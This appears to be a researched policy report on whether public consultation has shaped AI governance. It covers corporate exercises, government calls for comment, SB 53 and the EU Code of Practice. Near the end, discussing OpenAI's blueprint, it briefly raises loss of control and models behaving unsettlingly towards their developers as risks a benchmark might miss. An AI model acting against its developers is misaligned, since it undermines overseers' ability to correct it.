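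Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees were active users who already found AI valuable, and that asking about hopes first may have made them more positive. In every country, Claude rated at least 60% of interviewees as positive about AI overall. In Pew's survey of the general population, half of Americans were more concerned than excited. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but Anthropic's interviewees were more positive, as one would expect.

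### When 80,000 answers are worth 12

It's tempting to think that so many interviews must make up for an unrepresentative sample. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, showed in 2018 why they don't. The error in a survey's average depends on three things:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population that answers, *σ* is how much opinions vary, and *ρ* is the correlation between answering the survey and holding the opinion. If people who fear AI are exactly as likely to answer as everyone else, *ρ* and the error are both zero.

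A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of about *σ*/√*n*. Setting the two errors equal gives the size of the random sample that would be about as accurate as the self-selected one:

effective sample size ≈ *f*/(1 − *f*) ÷ *ρ*²

If 80,000 of 260 million adults choose to answer a hypothetical survey, *f* is about 0.00031. With a correlation of 0.005, dividing *f* by the correlation squared (0.000025) gives about 12. The 80,000 answers are therefore about as informative as answers from 12 randomly chosen adults.

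A correlation of 0.005 is far larger than the 0.00006 or so that random selection from a population this large would typically produce. Yet a fairly ordinary difference in behaviour could account for it, such as if exactly half of all adults worry about AI and the worried are somewhat keener to answer.

| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 130 million | 130 million |
| People who answer | 51,400 | 28,600 |
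| Answers per 10,000 adults | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Share of the survey | 64% | 36% |

The survey would report that 64% of adults are worried, when 50% actually are. The usual formula for sampling error would give a margin of about a third of a percentage point either way, which would make the wrong answer look very precise. If twice as many people from each group answered, the result would still be 64%.

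In spring 2021, a survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 answers a week on COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. Valerie Bradley and colleagues (2021) compared it with official records and found that, even after weighting, it overstated the share of adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points. They showed that a survey of that size can be no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. An Ipsos panel with about 1,000 answers a week was much more accurate.

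Nobody can calculate the correlation for Anthropic's interviews without knowing what the people who weren't interviewed think, so the effective size could be well above 12 or below it. Weighting helps only where the organisers have measured the traits that make people answer. The formula applies to averages, and an organiser can still learn that a problem exists from a single good interview. Anthropic's results could reasonably be used to find questions for a disclosure report, but they shouldn't be used to decide which questions matter most to the public. Landemore's plan to question hundreds of millions of chatbot users would face the same problem.

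### Has anyone asked how much risk is acceptable?

None of these exercises asked how large a chance of catastrophe the public would accept, which is the question that matters most for a safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company says it consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators, when it sets its risk tolerance (the most risk it is willing to accept).

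Google DeepMind scored 10%, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, G42, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored 0%. Google DeepMind got its 10% for saying that it draws on good research and on information shared through industry forums, not for anything involving the public.

The evaluation covers only written commitments, so a company that consulted people without mentioning it in its framework would score zero. Scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Neither point changes much here, because no framework describes a process for asking the public. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall scores (34% and 33%), and both had run public exercises by then. But those exercises dealt with how a chatbot should answer, and the companies made decisions about catastrophic risk themselves. Anthropic released a new version of its framework while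 the researchers were finishing the study, so its score may be out of date.

A company that cared only about its ranking could easily ignore this gap, because full marks for consultation would add less than one percentage point to its total under the study's weights.

It would also be hard to consult the public about the current frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that no company states its risk tolerance in terms of both how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. xAI, for example, sets a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but doesn't say what probability of such an attack it would accept. An assembly could discuss whether a one-in-10,000 chance per year was tolerable and what benefits would justify it, but would struggle to discuss a phrase as vague as "severe harm". A company would have to disclose more before it could ask a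 useful question, which may be one reason nobody has asked.

### The charge of participation-washing

Critics suspect that companies consult people in order to look accountable. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano, warns of this and calls it "participation-washing". The paper argues that being involved doesn't mean having power, because people already take part in machine learning, usually without much recognition or pay, when they label data or solve the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots. It also objects to short consultations in which a company collects what it needs from a community and leaves. It argues that companies should treat participation as work, with consent and payment, and build relationships that last beyond one project.

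The title of VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* suggests that journalists had a similar suspicion about OpenAI's grants. Critics can point out that the companies chose the questions, that organisers removed answers that fell outside them, and that the companies learned commercially valuable things, such as what users want from an AI agent. Lara Groves and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners and experts about participation in commercial AI laboratories. They heard that it was expensive and scattered across teams, and that companies had no incentive to be open about it. That lack of incentive could explain why it is so hard to find out what became of many exercises.

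The companies' best reply is that they never offered these exercises as a replacement for law. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* says that truly democratic processes are a high bar, and describes the company's efforts as "complements rather than substitutes for regulation of AI by governments". Kris Rose, who was then at Meta, told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how to use public input but that "the commitment is very real". The companies can also point out that, as a result of these exercises, OpenAI changed its Model Spec and Anthropic added a principle to Claude's constitution. Huang and colleagues published their anonymised data and their code, so critics can check how they turned votes into rules. A company that only wanted good publicity could have commissioned a flattering poll with much less effort.

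This is a fair defence against the claim that the exercises were empty, but a weaker one against the complaint about who sets the agenda. A company that asks how polite its chatbot should be, and then follows the answer, has listened sincerely, but about something that places very little burden on it. Publishing unflattering test results or delaying a release would be a much greater burden, and no company has asked the public about either. The results so far fit Font and colleagues' finding that local authorities in Spain were most likely to adopt proposals that were cheap and fitted existing policy.

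### Anthropic's promise to report back

Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (July 2026) asks the public to send in their hardest questions about AI, including its effects on jobs, society and families. The company promises to "publicly track and report the specific actions" it takes to address them, and to be clear about where it might fall short. This promise could answer part of the criticism.

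Unlike the earlier exercises, which had a narrow format, the pledge lets people choose their own subject. A nurse could ask what Anthropic would tell hospitals if one of its models helped someone make a pathogen, and a translator could ask what the company knows about how the next model will affect her trade. If Anthropic published specific replies, the pledge would be close to the promise that the International Association for Public Participation attaches to consultation, which includes telling people how their input influenced the decision.

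But the announcement gives no date for a first report and doesn't explain how Anthropic will choose among the questions. It doesn't commit Anthropic to answering each main point or to giving reasons for refusing a request. It also doesn't name anyone outside the company who would check the reports. The people who write in will be self-selected, so the number of questions on a subject would be a poor measure of how many people care about it.

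A broken promise could still have consequences, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but this promise would be difficult to break. If a thousand people asked Anthropic to publish a confidential incident report, the company could describe its general work on safety and say that it had reported an action.

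## What came of government consultations on AI?

Unlike companies, governments can turn what they hear in a public consultation into law. Several governments have invited comments on AI since 2023, but few can show what the comments changed. Britain and Taiwan are partial exceptions, though in both countries organised groups or the officials' own plans explain some of what changed.

### Three calls for comment

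*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares how Australia, Colombia and the United States asked for comments on AI. It looks at how each government advertised its call, what background information it supplied, who responded, and whether officials could show that they had used the comments.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Models whose weights anyone can download |
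| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published submissions) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (74%) |
| Official reply | Interim response five months later | Final roadmap six days later | Report in July 2024 |

That is roughly one submission for every 52,000 people in Australia, 700,000 in Colombia and one million in the United States. The respondents were also self-selected, and Aaronson and Moreno think most of the American ones already had a stake in the debate over open models.

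Colombia made it hardest to take part. Its science ministry released the draft two days before the consultation opened, did not include it in the announcement, and posted the call on social media only five days before the deadline. One respondent had trouble finding the draft. Most answers came from academics, whom the ministry had already consulted separately.

In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, advertised its call for comments through speeches at Washington think tanks and a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. About a third of the individuals who replied were anonymous, and this group strongly favoured open models.

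Australia tried harder to consult people. Besides taking written submissions, it held an online town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables for another 204, though it didn't publish who attended. Australians may also have been unusually willing to comment because, while the consultation was open, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had used an automated system to claim welfare debts unlawfully.

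Only Australia gave the public a substantial answer. In its interim response, the government matched people's concerns to planned measures and replied to particular suggestions, including one from the software company Salesforce and one from an anonymous individual. It also set up a temporary expert group to advise on AI guardrails, after submissions called for specialised oversight.

Colombia's ministry wrote that comments had improved its roadmap, but it kept the structure and content of the draft and marked no changes. When Aaronson and Moreno asked for details, the ministry replied that its staff had analysed the comments and included the relevant ones. Six days before NTIA's comment period ended, the agency's head said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns", without saying what they were. The agency's final report did not explain how the comments had affected it.

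Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. They graded them on the International Association for Public Participation's scale, to which they added two steps: acknowledging comments and responding to them. All three governments reached only the acknowledging step. That grade seems too high for Colombia and the United States, which never told people how their comments had influenced the decision, though the association expects this. Australia did tell people, so its grade seems slightly low.

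Australia's later actions support the harsher verdict, though. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and general-purpose models. One would have required companies to share information about their data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain. In December 2025, more than a year after the expert group's term had ended, the government dropped the plan and decided to rely mainly on existing laws.

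The study can miss influence because it relies on what governments wrote down. NTIA eventually advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them, which is roughly what many commenters wanted. The comments may have persuaded the agency, or it may already have held that view. Aaronson and Moreno examined only one call for comments in each country, and chose countries that publish the comments they receive. Canada, for example, doesn't publish them, for privacy reasons. Governments that publish comments are probably more open than most, so a wider sample might look worse.

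Most of Aaronson and Moreno's recommendations would help more people take part. Governments would teach people about AI, write background material that ordinary readers can follow, advertise through celebrities and other trusted people, and hold regular online town halls. They would try especially hard to reach people without reliable internet access, and could use AI models to summarise large numbers of comments. They would also keep a permanent contact point and show how they had responded to comments.

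The duty to respond matters most. Across OECD countries, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. Wider advertising would bring in more people, but most of them would expect the process to be pointless, and it would be if officials carried on as before.

### Britain's 11,520 answers

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the UK government asked how copyright law should treat the training of AI models. It set out four options and said it preferred the one that would let developers train on copyright works unless the owner opted out, but require them to be more open about what they had used. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 responses, more than 20 times as many as Australia received.

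The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement to Parliament, gives the result for the roughly 10,100 people and organisations that used the online survey:

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Let developers train unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Let developers train, with no opt-out | 0.5% |

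More than 3,000 responses followed template letters or survey answers that campaigners had circulated. Even if 3,000 of these came through the online survey and all of them backed licensing, removing them would leave support for licensing at about 83%. The mix of respondents matters more, because most responses came from the creative industries and other copyright owners, while most respondents from the technology sector preferred one of the two exceptions. The 88% is therefore a poor measure of what the British public wants, but a fairly good sign of the strength of feeling among people whose work AI companies might use.

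About 80 officials read the responses, because the government had promised that a human would read every one without help from AI. On 18 March 2026 the government announced that the opt-out plan was no longer its preferred option, but it didn't adopt compulsory licensing either. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reports that narrower exceptions, such as one for research, are still possible. It also quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a commentator on AI and copyright, who called the outcome a delay.

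### What happened to training-data disclosure?

The British consultation also covered what AI developers must disclose. Most respondents wanted developers to reveal the sources of their training material. The creative industries wanted this to be a legal duty, so that they could find out who had used their work and ask for payment. Technology companies also supported transparency, but wanted high-level commitments led by industry.

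The UK government agreed that more openness would help copyright owners and proposed to "work with industry and experts to develop best practice", but it created no legal duty. In an analysis for a law firm, *UK Government Report On Copyright And AI Concludes More Evidence Is Needed*, Newton (2026) notes that transparency was the only subject with apparently broad support, but that the government made no concrete proposal on it.

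The agreement was too general to become a rule. A photographer needs to know whether a developer copied her pictures, and she can't learn that from a statement that the company trained on "publicly available images." She might be able to find out from a list of every picture used, but it would have billions of entries. The government would have learned more by asking photographers what they would need to see and developers what records they keep.

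*Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition for a statutory duty to disclose training material, passed 10,000 signatures in August 2026, which obliged the government to reply. Ministers answered that they were considering what information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide. They had opened the consultation 20 months earlier.

In an October letter, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, asked when the government would publish its review of how creators can control the use of their work, and which minister was now responsible for the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). The review is supposed to cover transparency.

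The design of the consultation probably made disclosure harder. The government had packaged its transparency measures with the exception that creators hated, and when it dropped the exception, it had no separate plan for transparency ready. Respondents who wanted both stronger copyright and a duty to disclose could say so in the comments, but the headline figures show only which of the four packages people chose.

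### The campaign behind the comments

The fate of the opt-out plan is unusually good evidence of outside influence. The government had written down what it wanted, respondents rejected it, and the government then changed its position. Vrydagh and Caluwaerts recommend comparing a government's positions before and after consultation in this way, to tell influence apart from uptake. It's harder to say who influenced the government.

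Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) credits a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rights holders. More than 1,000 musicians put their names to an album of recordings of empty studios, and newspapers ran matching front pages on the day the consultation closed. The House of Lords repeatedly voted to add copyright protections, including disclosure duties, to a data bill, and the Commons kept removing them. The dispute ended in a compromise that required the government to publish its report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*.

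By May 2025, sources close to the technology secretary were telling journalists that the opt-out plan was only one of several under consideration, according to Computer Weekly. The government didn't publish the survey figures until December. Officials could have seen the totals much sooner, but ministers were also facing opposition from famous singers and the House of Lords at the time.

The consultation still helped the campaign. Critics could say that only 3% of respondents supported the government, which is more persuasive than saying that some musicians are angry. People without famous connections could also add their objections to the total. But most of the pressure came from an industry that already had lawyers, trade bodies and access to ministers. This fits Cohen and Suzor's argument that people's ability to contest a decision depends on their ability to organise. Parents who worry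 about chatbots and homework have no comparable industry behind them.

Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* notes that the government had acknowledged it was a mistake to state a preference. Ministers may wrongly conclude that the next consultation should list its options without one, which would make it harder for people to know what they may need to oppose.

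### Taiwan's assembly on scam adverts

Taiwan's government chose participants for its consultation by lottery. By early 2024, fraudsters were using the faces of well-known Taiwanese investors and executives in online adverts, some made with AI. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to ask for opinions and volunteers. It selected about 450 volunteers who, as a group, roughly matched the population.

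Participants met online on 23 March 2024, using a video platform supplied by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In groups of about ten with an automated moderator, they discussed what large online platforms should do about fraudulent adverts. They also put questions to experts.

In July, less than four months later, parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. Several of its provisions closely match what participants had supported:

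- large advertising platforms must verify the identity of whoever places or pays for an advert;
- adverts must disclose who commissioned and paid for them, and whether they use AI to imitate a real person;
- a platform that breaks its duties can share liability for the money that victims lose;
- the authorities can have access to a platform restricted in serious cases.

The second provision is a disclosure rule, but it applies to advertising platforms, not to the companies that train AI models. The first provision supports it, because a label naming the advertiser is of little use if nobody has checked the name.

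But officials had already been moving in this direction. In June 2023, nine months before the assembly met, parliament made platforms disclose who was behind investment adverts and share liability for some fraudulent ones. The cabinet approved the wider bill in May 2024, so its lawyers had probably started work on it before the assembly. The people whose faces appeared in the adverts, who were rich and well connected, had also been demanding action.

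The restriction on access is the idea most likely to have come from the public. Tang has said that one group suggested slowing the connection to any foreign platform that ignored the rules, a little more each day. If no official had already thought of that, the assembly added something new. But Tang was the minister who ran the assembly, and there is no published list of the ministry's earlier plans to compare this account with.

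The assembly may have mattered more for the confidence it gave Tang's ministry. A ministry that regulates what appears online can expect accusations of censorship, especially in Taiwan, which was under martial law until 1987. Tang's ministry could reply that a cross-section of the population had heard the arguments and wanted platforms to check their advertisers. The assembly influenced the bill if it would otherwise have been weaker or slower, though nobody can prove that it would have been.

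### Large turnouts in Washington and Ottawa

The American government received almost as many comments as the British one when it prepared its AI Action Plan. In January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to write a plan to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. They asked for comments two weeks later and received just over 10,000 by mid-March. Many came from individual artists and writers who objected to companies training models on their work.

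The plan that followed in July did not address copyright. It encouraged open models, as Meta had urged, and proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws. The companies may not have changed much either, though the result looks like a victory for organised interests. Trump's order had already made deregulation the aim, so the administration was inclined to give them what they asked for. The plan didn't explain what officials had done with the comments.

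Canada gave the public 30 days in October 2025 to comment on its next AI strategy, and more than 11,000 people did. A task force drawn from industry, universities and other organisations separately advised the minister, Evan Solomon. He had already said in June that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI.

Unlike Britain, Canada used AI models to help sort the answers. It published a summary early in 2026, before the strategy, so people could read what others had said but not what the government had decided to do about it. Many civil-society groups and academics had objected that the process was rushed and gave industry too much weight, and some organised their own consultation.

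### How an index grades consultation

A country can score well on public participation without changing anything in response to what the public says. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. For the one indicator out of 22 that covers public participation, researchers looked for evidence of five things: a consultation on AI policy since 2024, an official summary of the comments or explanation of how officials handled them, public advice about AI risks, a national programme to teach people about AI, and a channel for complaints.

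| Grade | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S (highest) | All five |
| A | A consultation, plus either a published response or a complaints channel |
| B | A consultation, plus risk advice or an education programme |
| C | Any one of a consultation, risk advice or an education programme |
| D | None of those three |

Nearly 40% of the countries, which must mean nine, earned an S or an A. The World Internet Conference treats these grades as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". By the same standard, ten countries have such arrangements for disclosure and transparency reporting, and six have them for reporting AI incidents.

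The standards for the grades are low. A government can get an A by inviting comments and running a complaints line, without replying to the comments. Even for an S, a summary of what people said is enough. Britain's copyright consultation would be enough on its own for an A, though it has produced no disclosure rule. The researchers counted an arrangement as missing if they couldn't find public evidence of it, so some governments may do more than their grade suggests. The World Internet Conference deliberately gives no overall scores or rankings.

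A better indicator would record whether a government published its plans before consulting, responded to the main comments afterwards, and either identified at least one decision that those comments changed or explained why they changed none. Researchers could check this from public documents. Judging by Aaronson and Moreno's three cases, few countries would meet all three criteria.

### What the successful cases share

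The number of responses doesn't explain which consultations affected policy. About 450 Taiwanese helped shape or strengthen a law, while 10,000 Americans had no visible effect on the Action Plan. Britain's 11,520 responses helped stop one proposal but haven't yet led to another.

Timing better explains which consultations influenced policy. Taiwan's cabinet approved its fraud bill within weeks of the assembly, so the bill could include the assembly's proposals. In Britain, the data bill was already before Parliament, so the Lords were able to get a deadline from ministers who might have preferred to wait. By contrast, Colombia's roadmap was nearly finished when the ministry consulted on it, and Trump had settled the direction of the Action Plan before anyone could comment.

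The question was also specific in both places. Taiwanese participants discussed what a platform should do before it accepts an advert, and British respondents had a plan to oppose. Rejecting a plan is much easier than agreeing on its replacement, which is partly why British creators defeated the opt-out but haven't won a duty to disclose. The Taiwanese participants had the advantage that a minister who wanted to act had asked them for solutions.

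Ministers in both countries also could not easily treat the subject as technical, because Taiwanese families were losing their savings and British musicians expected to lose income. Most people have not yet faced such a definite loss in connection with a frontier developer's safety framework. Emergency department staff who had struggled through an outbreak without knowing what a model had helped someone make would get a minister's attention much more easily, but by then disclosure would come too late to help with that outbreak.

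## Did public input shape the frontier transparency laws?

Ordinary people had little traceable influence on the frontier transparency laws. Academics, campaign groups and companies had much more, and companies often used their influence to narrow the rules. The record is clearest in California, where a group of experts published a draft report, invited comments and listed what it had changed. Legislative staff there also recorded what lawmakers cut from the bill to satisfy its opponents.

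### Sixty comments in California

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on governing frontier AI. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments through an online form with five questions, according to the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. It published the final version on 17 June.

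The group received just over 60 submissions, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). That is about one for every 650,000 Californians, close to the rate in Colombia's consultation. Academics, businesses and civil-society groups sent the vast majority. The group intended the submission form to gather views from "a wide range of experts", and it had already shown the draft to 24 named reviewers, mostly academics and policy specialists.

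The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) claimed "robust public participation in the drafting process", but hardly anyone outside the field filled in the form, which was open to everyone.

The working group was better than most governments at telling people what it had done with their comments. Bommasani and colleagues summarise the criticisms and list the changes to each section, but they don't name the commenters. They attribute the changes jointly to the comments, their own further review and the pace of AI development, so readers can match a criticism to a change but can't tell whether it led to the change.

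Some commenters published their submissions, including the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group. The table traces CDT's requests, and two subjects that other people raised, through to the law.

| Request | Final report | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge that the First Amendment limits forced disclosure (CDT) | Added | No specific provision |
| Tie disclosure to a clear purpose (CDT and others) | Added | Ten required topics for each framework |
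| Explain how a company decides a model is safe enough to release (CDT) | Not among the listed changes | Required in the framework |
| Publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat safety tests (CDT) | Not among the listed changes | Summaries only |
| Update reports regularly, not just at major releases (CDT) | Not among the listed changes | Yearly review of the framework; reports still tied to releases |
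| Say more about whistleblowers (several people) | Added a reference to protecting non-employees | Protects certain employees only |
| Study AI's effects on work (several people) | Out of scope, but added a reference to economic monitoring | Nothing |

The First Amendment row is the strongest evidence of influence, because the final report also cites CDT's own guide to the subject. The clearest success of CDT, a civil-liberties group, was therefore to add a reason for caution about compulsory disclosure. The row on release decisions is weaker evidence, since several companies' frameworks already described how they made those decisions.

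The last row covers the public's most common fear, AI's effect on jobs. The working group interpreted Newsom's request as excluding the future of work, but people wrote in about it anyway. The report also cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. Their concerns included jobs, national security and social stability. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that carefully designed policies could "assuage" such concerns, but they did not use the concerns to decide what companies should disclose.

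### What the opponents won

The version of SB 53 that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2025 was mostly about protecting whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Three weeks after the working group's final report, he added provisions on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's three co-sponsors, said these drew on the group's recommendations. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* also concludes that the report "clearly informed" the drafting.

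The order of events supports the view that the report shaped the law, but Wiener had already wanted companies to publish safety documents under SB 1047. The report probably helped him mainly by making the bill hard for Newsom to veto, since Newsom had commissioned the recommendations himself.

Legislators then narrowed the bill, most recently on 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, lists the cuts they had made since July "to address opposition concerns". Among them:

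- independent audits, which would have started in 2030, disappeared;
- the revenue threshold for most duties rose from $100 million to $500 million;
- the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million;
- assessments of models that developers use internally, which the public would have seen, became confidential summaries for the state;
- some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused harm;
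- contractors lost whistleblower protection.

The change to incident reporting mattered within a year. If legislators had not added the condition of actual harm, OpenAI might have had to report the Medicare breach to California.

At least one change, by contrast, broadened the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The July version set the threshold at harm to more than 100 people, and the September version lowered it to more than 50.

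The cuts are much better evidence of influence than the comments on the draft report, because the committee recorded the earlier text, the later text and whom the changes were meant to satisfy. The number of supporters doesn't explain the outcome. More than 50 organisations had registered support, including unions, parents' groups and Anthropic, while only nine, all business or trade associations, had registered opposition, either outright or unless the bill was amended. The opponents didn't get everything they wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty and objected to quarterly reports on internal models, but the signed law has no such grace period and keeps the reports.

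The committee considered the narrowed bill on 11 September, six days after the last amendments. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a record of the hearing, shows that the chair allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each. Everyone else could give only their name, organisation and position on the bill, so they could not say what they wanted companies to disclose.

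### Anthropic's proposal and the dates

Anthropic published a plan for a transparency law on 7 July 2025. *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (Bennett, 2025) dates the transparency amendments to the next day, 8 July. The plan and the amendments have a lot in common. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would make large developers publish a safety framework, release a system card with each new model, justify redactions and keep old frameworks for five years. It would also make it illegal to lie about following the safety framework.

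Legislative lawyers could not have copied all this in one day, though Anthropic may have shared its ideas with them earlier. A simpler explanation is that both texts describe what companies already did. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) compares its proposed framework to the company's own policy and to those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Senator Scott Wiener said SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The companies therefore influenced the law mainly by inventing the documents it made compulsory, which the public had no part in designing.

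SB 53 goes further than Anthropic proposed in some ways. It explicitly covers cyberattacks, requires companies to report incidents to the state, and gives them no right to avoid a penalty by fixing a violation within 30 days. But Anthropic had suggested an annual revenue threshold of around $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million, exempting companies that another AI company had thought the law might cover. Anthropic invited start-ups to comment on the thresholds, but its framework would not have required developers to consult anyone.

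### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, before California had finished its own. It would have required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group. The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing changes with the legislature. The rewritten law of March 2026 cut the fines to a tenth of those amounts, dropped the restriction on releases and took much of its wording from SB 53.

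New York governors often negotiate such changes with legislative leaders in private, and nobody has to hold a hearing or invite comments. New York therefore adopted concessions that California legislators had made to business groups, such as the $500 million threshold, without giving the public a formal chance to object.

Illinois also adopted much of California's text, but restored the independent audits. Its legislators had already introduced a bill with audits in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued that, without audits, California would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to catch violations. The group also quoted Newsom's own assessment of SB 53, that it "does a little, not enough".

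People in Illinois can file an online "witness slip" for or against a bill before a committee. Filing a slip is easier than travelling to the capitol, but legislators don't have to answer it.

### A thousand stakeholders in Brussels

The EU consulted far more people on its Code of Practice than California did on its report. The AI Office received about 430 submissions in an open consultation in the summer of 2024. Thirteen independent experts then wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, or more than 1,400, according to Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025.

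The participants were mostly organisations and specialists. The European Commission lists model providers, companies that build on their models, industry bodies, civil-society groups, copyright owners, academics and independent experts. A translator worried about her job could have been heard through an association, but nobody chose participants by lottery or sought out people whom no organisation represented.

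Even the participants had unequal access. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that only ten preselected people could speak at each meeting. Everyone could submit written questions and feedback, usually within two weeks. Model providers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. After criticism of the third draft, providers had further consultations before the final text appeared.

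The Commission justified the workshops by saying that providers were the Code's "main addressees". This is reasonable, because the companies that have to follow a rule know best whether it is workable. But the people the rule was meant to protect had no equivalent workshops. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human-rights group WITNESS, criticises a "closed-doors process conducted with industry". Industry groups mostly complained that the Code was too restrictive, while civil-society groups thought the drafters gave in to companies too often. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the drafters were even-handed, since only industry had private workshops.

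Comments changed the drafts, most visibly on copyright. COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for wider access to culture and knowledge, reports that the drafters deleted a duty to check datasets obtained from third parties after every category of stakeholder criticised it. They also reworked measures to stop models from producing copies of protected works after both model providers and civil-society groups objected.

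Civil-society groups had less success when companies did not share their objections. By the third draft, large-scale discrimination had moved from the risks every signatory must assess to those it should merely consider, and many groups opposed the change. Three examples are too few to prove a pattern, but they fit the complaint that companies had more influence.

### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, too late to have shaped the Californian or New York rules. It proposes that Congress adopt the common core of the state laws, give a bigger role to CAISI, the federal body that tests models, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analyses the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

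Khan calls the blueprint's definition of safety its most consequential framing choice. The definition covers only catastrophic risks: cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up its own development. It leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. She thinks this choice is defensible because the risks it covers are the ones that could end in catastrophe, but also convenient for developers because it shifts much of the burden to government.

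The blueprint also proposes institutions that can update their standards as AI changes. Khan points out that an agency can't rewrite binding rules whenever it likes, and that the blueprint leaves out notice and comment, the procedure that requires federal agencies to invite comments on a proposed rule, usually for a month or two, and respond to the significant ones. If an agency ignores a serious objection, a court can strike down the rule. Khan argues that open consultation helps prevent companies from capturing the regulator, and that a predictable process helps companies plan.

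Leaving this out of a policy paper may matter less than it seems, because the Administrative Procedure Act generally applies to binding federal rules unless Congress says otherwise. But much of CAISI's power would come from how it measured danger, and it could probably publish its measurement methods as technical guidance, which doesn't normally require notice and comment. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of the most important methods with frontier developers, using data they supply. "Whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous," Khan writes (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI accelerates AI development). If CAISI measured only how fast models could write code, an unsettling change in how models behaved towards their developers might never count as progress toward RSI.

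OpenAI says that democratic governments, not companies, must set the rules. It would also require developers to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they responded. But it expects to refine the details through "continued engagement among policymakers, industry, and technical experts". The public would get more information but would influence the rules mainly by voting.

Notice and comment wouldn't guarantee ordinary people much influence either, since a duty to respond to comments doesn't bring in people who never send one. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied 40 federal rules and found that businesses sent more than half of the comments and that agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses wanted.

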